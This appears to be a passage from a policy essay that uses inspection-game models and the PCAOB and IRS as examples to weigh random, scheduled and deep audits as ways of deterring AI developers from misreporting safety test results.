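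The extra $15 million buys a lot of deterrence. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $500 million by omitting a test result. Yearly audits that found the omission 60% of the time were enough to deter the developer, because the EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion then cost it $900 million on average. If a coin toss decides whether each audit happens, the average fine falls to $450 million, which is less than the gain, so the developer omits the result.

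### The inspection game

The deterrence condition assumes that the regulator chooses p and keeps to it. In practice, a regulator may decide each year whether an audit is worth the effort, while developers try to guess what it will do. Game theorists call this the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out a standard version in which neither side commits in advance.

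Suppose a developer gains $100 million by misreporting and loses $400 million if caught. An audit costs the regulator $5 million and always detects misreporting. Catching misreporting is worth $50 million to the regulator, counting the harm prevented and the credit from legislators. The table shows what each side gains or loses.

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer misreports | Developer −$300 million, regulator +$45 million | Developer +$100 million, regulator 0 |
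| Developer reports honestly | Developer 0, regulator −$5 million | Both 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the developer always misreported, the regulator would always audit, so the developer would stop. The regulator would then save its $5 million, and misreporting would pay again. In the only stable outcome, both sides are unpredictable, and each acts at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

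- The regulator breaks even on an audit when $50 million times the chance of misreporting equals $5 million. The developer therefore misreports 10% of the time.
- The developer breaks even on misreporting when $400 million times the audit probability equals $100 million. The regulator therefore audits 25% of the time.

If legislators double the fine to $800 million, the developer breaks even at an audit rate of 12.5%, so the regulator halves its audits. The developer still misreports 10% of the time, because that figure depends only on the regulator's costs and rewards. But halving the cost of an audit would halve misreporting to 5%.

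This result assumes that the fine doesn't affect what the regulator gains from an audit. If the regulator's credit doubled with the fine, catching a violation would be worth $100 million to the regulator, and misreporting would also fall to 5%. Agarwal and colleagues met the same problem when training AI models to check each other. They repeatedly adjusted both models' rewards, which reduced false answers on programming tests by up to 52%. A legislature can't revise an audit office's incentives that often, but it could judge the office by the audits it completes instead of the violations it finds.

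Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that fines regain their deterrent effect in finite populations. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy peers who did better, and chance eventually leaves everyone in each group behaving alike. Large penalties make crime more likely to die out. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also work well, while medium ones work worst. When inspectors are very scarce, the size of the penalty again makes no difference.

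These simulations are a poor guide to how six AI developers would behave. The simulated citizens learn only by imitation, so once nobody commits crimes, nobody can start again. A developer's lawyers, however, could work out that lying would benefit the company without seeing another developer lie.

A regulator can deter misreporting by committing to an audit rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and can commit to a random plan for using them. The other side then obeys the law as long as any inspections remain. In the example with the $400 million fine, committing to an audit rate of 26% would make misreporting unprofitable. Without that commitment, the regulator would audit only slightly less often but would face false reports 10% of the time.

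### Keeping a promise to audit at random

Once developers are honest, a regulator that has promised random audits can save money by quietly skipping some. One way to make the promise credible, suggested in *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), is for a regulator that oversees many firms to inspect a fixed share of them each year and publish the results, so that anyone can check how many audits it did.

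Sampling works badly with only six developers. Suppose a regulator promised to toss a coin for each developer to decide whether to audit it, and then audited only two. Nobody could tell whether the regulator had broken its promise, because six tosses produce two heads or fewer 34% of the time. With 6,000 developers, auditing only 2,000 would prove that the regulator had broken its promise. A fixed quota of three audits a year is easy to check, but it lets developers work out when they won't be audited.

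Achim and Knoepfle's other suggestion suits a small industry better. One body schedules the audits and another carries them out, so the body that decides doesn't bear the cost. They cite German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the agency BaFin schedules audits and Germany's central bank carries them out. An AI regulator could ask a separate office to draw the year's audits and publish a hash of the list in January. When the office released the list in December, anyone could check whether auditors had followed it.

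Without a commitment of this kind, a regulator in Achim and Knoepfle's model gains nothing from random inspections. It does best with predictable ones. If the regulator misses a predictable inspection, the company notices immediately and stops complying, so the regulator has a strong reason to carry out each one. A law that requires yearly audits of every developer has the same advantage, since everyone can see whether an audit took place.

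A long gap between random audits can also weaken deterrence, even when the regulator is doing its best. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit often. Each period without an audit makes the firm doubt that capacity more. Under certain conditions, the firm breaks the rules after a long enough gap, even though the inspector is capable and trying as hard as possible.

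Suppose a developer thinks its regulator is equally likely to be strong, with a 50% chance of auditing it each year, or weak, with a 10% chance. The developer expects a 30% chance of an audit in the first year. After three years without one, it puts the chance that the regulator is weak at 85% and expects only a 16% chance of an audit in the fourth year. If a regulator tosses a separate coin each year to decide whether to audit each of six developers, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them will go unaudited for the first three years.

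Scheduled audits have the opposite weakness. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2018) describes "window dressing", in which a firm works hard before a known inspection date and relaxes afterwards. Under the paper's best policy, each inspection is followed by a period without inspections, and then by inspection at random. This suits firms whose quality changes slowly, but an AI developer could release a new model during the period without inspections.

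Window dressing does more harm when a company can fix problems quickly. Achim and Knoepfle find that predictable inspections become extremely expensive when compliance can change quickly, because the regulator has to inspect more and more often. This strengthens the case for unannounced checks of things a company can fix in a day, such as night-time staffing.

### Auditing past violators more often

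Firms often obey rules even when the fines look too small to compel them. *Regulatory dealing* describes this puzzle at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which rarely pursued the violations it observed and imposed small expected penalties on those it did pursue. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an explanation in which the agency divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between the groups according to what inspectors find.

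Suppose a firm gains $100 a year by breaking a rule, the law caps the fine at $150, and auditors detect every violation. The authority can audit about 38% of firms a year. If it draws them from a single list, a violator expects to lose $58, so every firm breaks the rule. The authority keeps two lists instead:

- It audits 20% of firms on the good list each year. A violator pays no fine but moves to the watch list.
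- It audits 50% of firms on the watch list. A violator pays $150 and stays there, while a firm that passes has a one in four chance of returning to the good list.

The expected fine on the watch list is $75, which is still less than the gain. But a firm that breaks the rule there also gives up its chance of returning to the good list, where it could break the rule without a fine. If the firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, that chance is worth about $29. The total loss of about $104 is more than the gain, so firms on the watch list comply.

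In the long run, each firm spends about 62% of its years on the watch list. The authority has raised compliance from zero to 62% with about the same number of audits and the same maximum fine.

The scheme works only because firms on the good list can break the rule with little penalty, which gives firms that have been taken off the list a reason to return. An environmental agency might accept some pollution in exchange for better compliance overall, but a safety regulator could hardly let each developer hide a dangerous test result before scrutinizing that developer closely.

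The scheme's effectiveness elsewhere is also in doubt. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's result depends heavily on assuming that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. AI developers differ greatly in size and finances. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply between the groups than the model predicts.

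If there are only a few firms and an authority audits each one every year, it can't raise p after a violation. It could instead make the next audits deeper, add unannounced visits or assign a permanent team of supervisors. If this extra scrutiny is expensive for the company, it can deter even a first violation. Suppose auditors have a 60% chance of catching the $500 million omission, and the fine is only $1 million. If being caught also led to several years of strict supervision that cost the developer $1 billion in delays, the expected loss would be about $600 million.

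A regulator that deals with the same six companies every year may also bargain with them. *Regulatory dealing* suggests that agencies tolerate violations in some areas to get better compliance in others, which offers another explanation for the puzzle Harrington addressed. An AI regulator might overlook late incident notices from a developer that gives it generous access to internal tests. Such a trade could improve safety, but outsiders would find it hard to tell apart from regulatory capture.

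### How the PCAOB inspects six large audit firms

The PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, already oversees a group of about this size. Under its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, it annually inspects any firm that regularly audits more than 100 companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. The annual group has six firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Grant Thornton.

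The PCAOB selects some of each firm's audits and examines parts of them, and the firm has no say in the selection. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits. They chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies current problems chose the other four.

Three of the 64 audits had serious deficiencies, meaning Deloitte did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts or financial controls. In one, Deloitte had tested revenue with too small a sample. Inspectors had chosen all three because of their risk.

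The PCAOB uses random selection to make its inspections less predictable, and it warns that its selections are not a representative sample. Twelve random audits would also be too few to measure how common deficiencies are in Deloitte's audits. Even if none of the 12 had a deficiency that inspectors could have found, up to 22% of Deloitte's other audits could have had one.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) compares the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies over several years.

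| Inspection year | Big Four combined | EY |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

Inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The two other firms inspected every year did much worse, with 2025 deficiency rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

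According to a calculation on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, chance alone would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's between 2024 and 2025 only once in 14,000 times. Either the firms improved dramatically or the inspections changed. During the second Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The 2025 results also came out in August 2026, while the previous year's had come out in March.

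Audit firms can challenge findings in a draft report before the PCAOB publishes it. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the board removed some findings at the firms' request, but describes this as speculation because the process is confidential. The firms had also been improving for two years. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the 2025 rate would have been about 17%.

A larger random sample could have helped settle the question. If the PCAOB had randomly selected 60 audits from each firm every year, a change in how inspectors target risky audits could not explain the fall. Inspectors could still have become more lenient. A separate team could test for that by re-examining some of the same audits without knowing the original findings.

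For AI, this is evidence that a regulator can visit six powerful firms every year and sample their work without letting them influence the selection. It is also evidence that yearly visits don't protect a regulator from political pressure, and that published results can become hard to interpret when the regulator's leadership changes.

The PCAOB's two schedules could be useful if AI laws come to cover more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that fixed computing thresholds are likely to cover more developers as the cost of computing falls. A regulator with 60 covered developers could audit the six largest every year, along with 18 of the other 54 chosen at random. Each smaller developer would have a one in three chance of an audit in any year, and the regulator would carry out 24 audits a year instead of 60.

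### How the IRS treats its largest taxpayers

The IRS also audits a larger share of the people who could owe the most. For 2021, it audited 6.6% of individuals with incomes of at least $10 million, compared with 3.9% of those with $5 million to $10 million and 0.9% of those with $1 million to $5 million, according to its *Compliance presence*.

The IRS also runs programmes for large and international businesses that settle questions before a company files its return. Under an advance pricing agreement, the IRS and a multinational company agree on how to price transactions between the company's subsidiaries. In the Compliance Assurance Process, a company works with the IRS to resolve tax issues.

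An AI regulator with six developers could easily do something similar. For example, it could agree with each developer before a test on whether to count a model's refusals as successes or failures. The developer could then no longer choose the more flattering method after seeing the results, and an auditor would have a clear standard to check the report against. The regulator would still need audits, because a developer could leave out some test runs.

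### What a regulator can still choose at random

A regulator that audits every developer can still make it hard to predict when an audit will happen, what it will cover and who will conduct it. The table compares five things the regulator could choose at random.

| Drawn at random | Cost | Value of the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Auditors have to be ready all year, with security clearance | High for problems that a company can fix in days, low for old records |
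| Topic | Low if the auditors can cover several topics | High, because the company has to keep every topic in order |
| Records | Almost nothing, since auditors would read as many anyway | High if the company would otherwise pick the files, but none for evidence that isn't on the list |
| Depth | Less than a deep audit of every company | Moderate, because a company may gamble on a light audit |
| Auditor | Each new auditor needs time to learn about the company | Moderate, mainly because auditors can't count on keeping a client |

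Random selection of records is the best value because it adds almost nothing to the cost of an audit, and even a small sample can reveal a common fault. Khan points out that the yearly audit in OpenAI's proposed federal law would test whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report was complete. An auditor could also compare a random sample of redacted passages with the full version to check that each redaction was justified.

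Choosing topics at random allows a small team to make every topic subject to possible examination each year. Suppose there are ten topics, such as model security, incident reporting and tests for biological weapons, and auditors can examine three of them thoroughly each year. Each topic has a 30% chance of being chosen in one year and a 66% chance of being chosen at least once in three years. A fixed rotation would cover every topic within four years, but the company would know which ones it could neglect for now. The regulator could combine the two methods by examining the most dangerous topic every year and choosing the rest at random.

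Choosing at random which developers get a deep audit is harder to justify. Suppose a basic audit costs $2 million and finds the $500 million omission 20% of the time, while a deep audit costs $12 million and finds it 60% of the time. If the regulator randomly picks two of the six developers for a deep audit and gives the others a basic one, it spends $32 million. A developer that makes the omission then has a 33% chance of being caught. With the EU's maximum fine, its expected loss is $500 million, which is only just enough to deter it.

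Deep audits of all six developers would cost $72 million and raise the expected loss to $900 million. The extra $40 million is a small sum for a government worried about catastrophes. Choosing at random which developers get a deep audit makes more sense if the country has too few specialists for six deep audits.

Random assignment of auditors, which was part of the Gujarat reforms, is harder when only a few organizations are qualified, and new auditors need time to understand a developer's systems. A regulator could let auditors stay with a developer for several years and randomly assign only those who recheck their work.

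### When one missed violation is too many

The most serious objection to relying on samples is that some violations will go undiscovered, even if random audits deter misreporting on average. A tax agency that misses an evader loses some revenue and can try again the next year, but a safety regulator may have no second chance. If a developer hides a test result and someone then uses its model to build a biological weapon, a later audit can establish who was at fault but can't undo the harm.

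The objection is strongest when the regulator audits only a sample of companies. Suppose each of the six developers has a 2% chance each year of hiding a danger that would cause $5 billion of damage on average, and an audit has a 60% chance of finding it in time. If the regulator audits only three, extending the audits to the other three would cost $15 million and prevent expected damage of 3 × 0.02 × 0.6 × $5 billion = $180 million, or 12 times the cost.

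Yet auditing all six would still miss 40% of the hidden dangers. So a regulator that wants to prevent the worst outcomes also needs to check the most important claims before a developer releases a model, and to be able to delay the release. OpenAI's proposal includes a compulsory government evaluation before release. But Khan notes that the evaluators couldn't block a model, and that the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators missed a deadline. Khan also says that with only about five developers, government evaluations could be faster and more independent than a new system of private assessors.

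Anthropic has proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse a release. The FAA's record shows that this power isn't enough if officials rely too much on a company's account of its product. According to Achim and Knoepfle, the agency increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to save costs, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and congressional investigators largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

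If officials can't repeat every safety test before a release, they could repeat all the tests for catastrophic risks and a random selection of the others. They would need to draw that selection after the developer had submitted its results, so that the developer couldn't prepare only the tests it expected them to repeat. Some dangers appear only after release, when millions of people use a model in ways nobody tested, and officials would have to look for those in records of real use.
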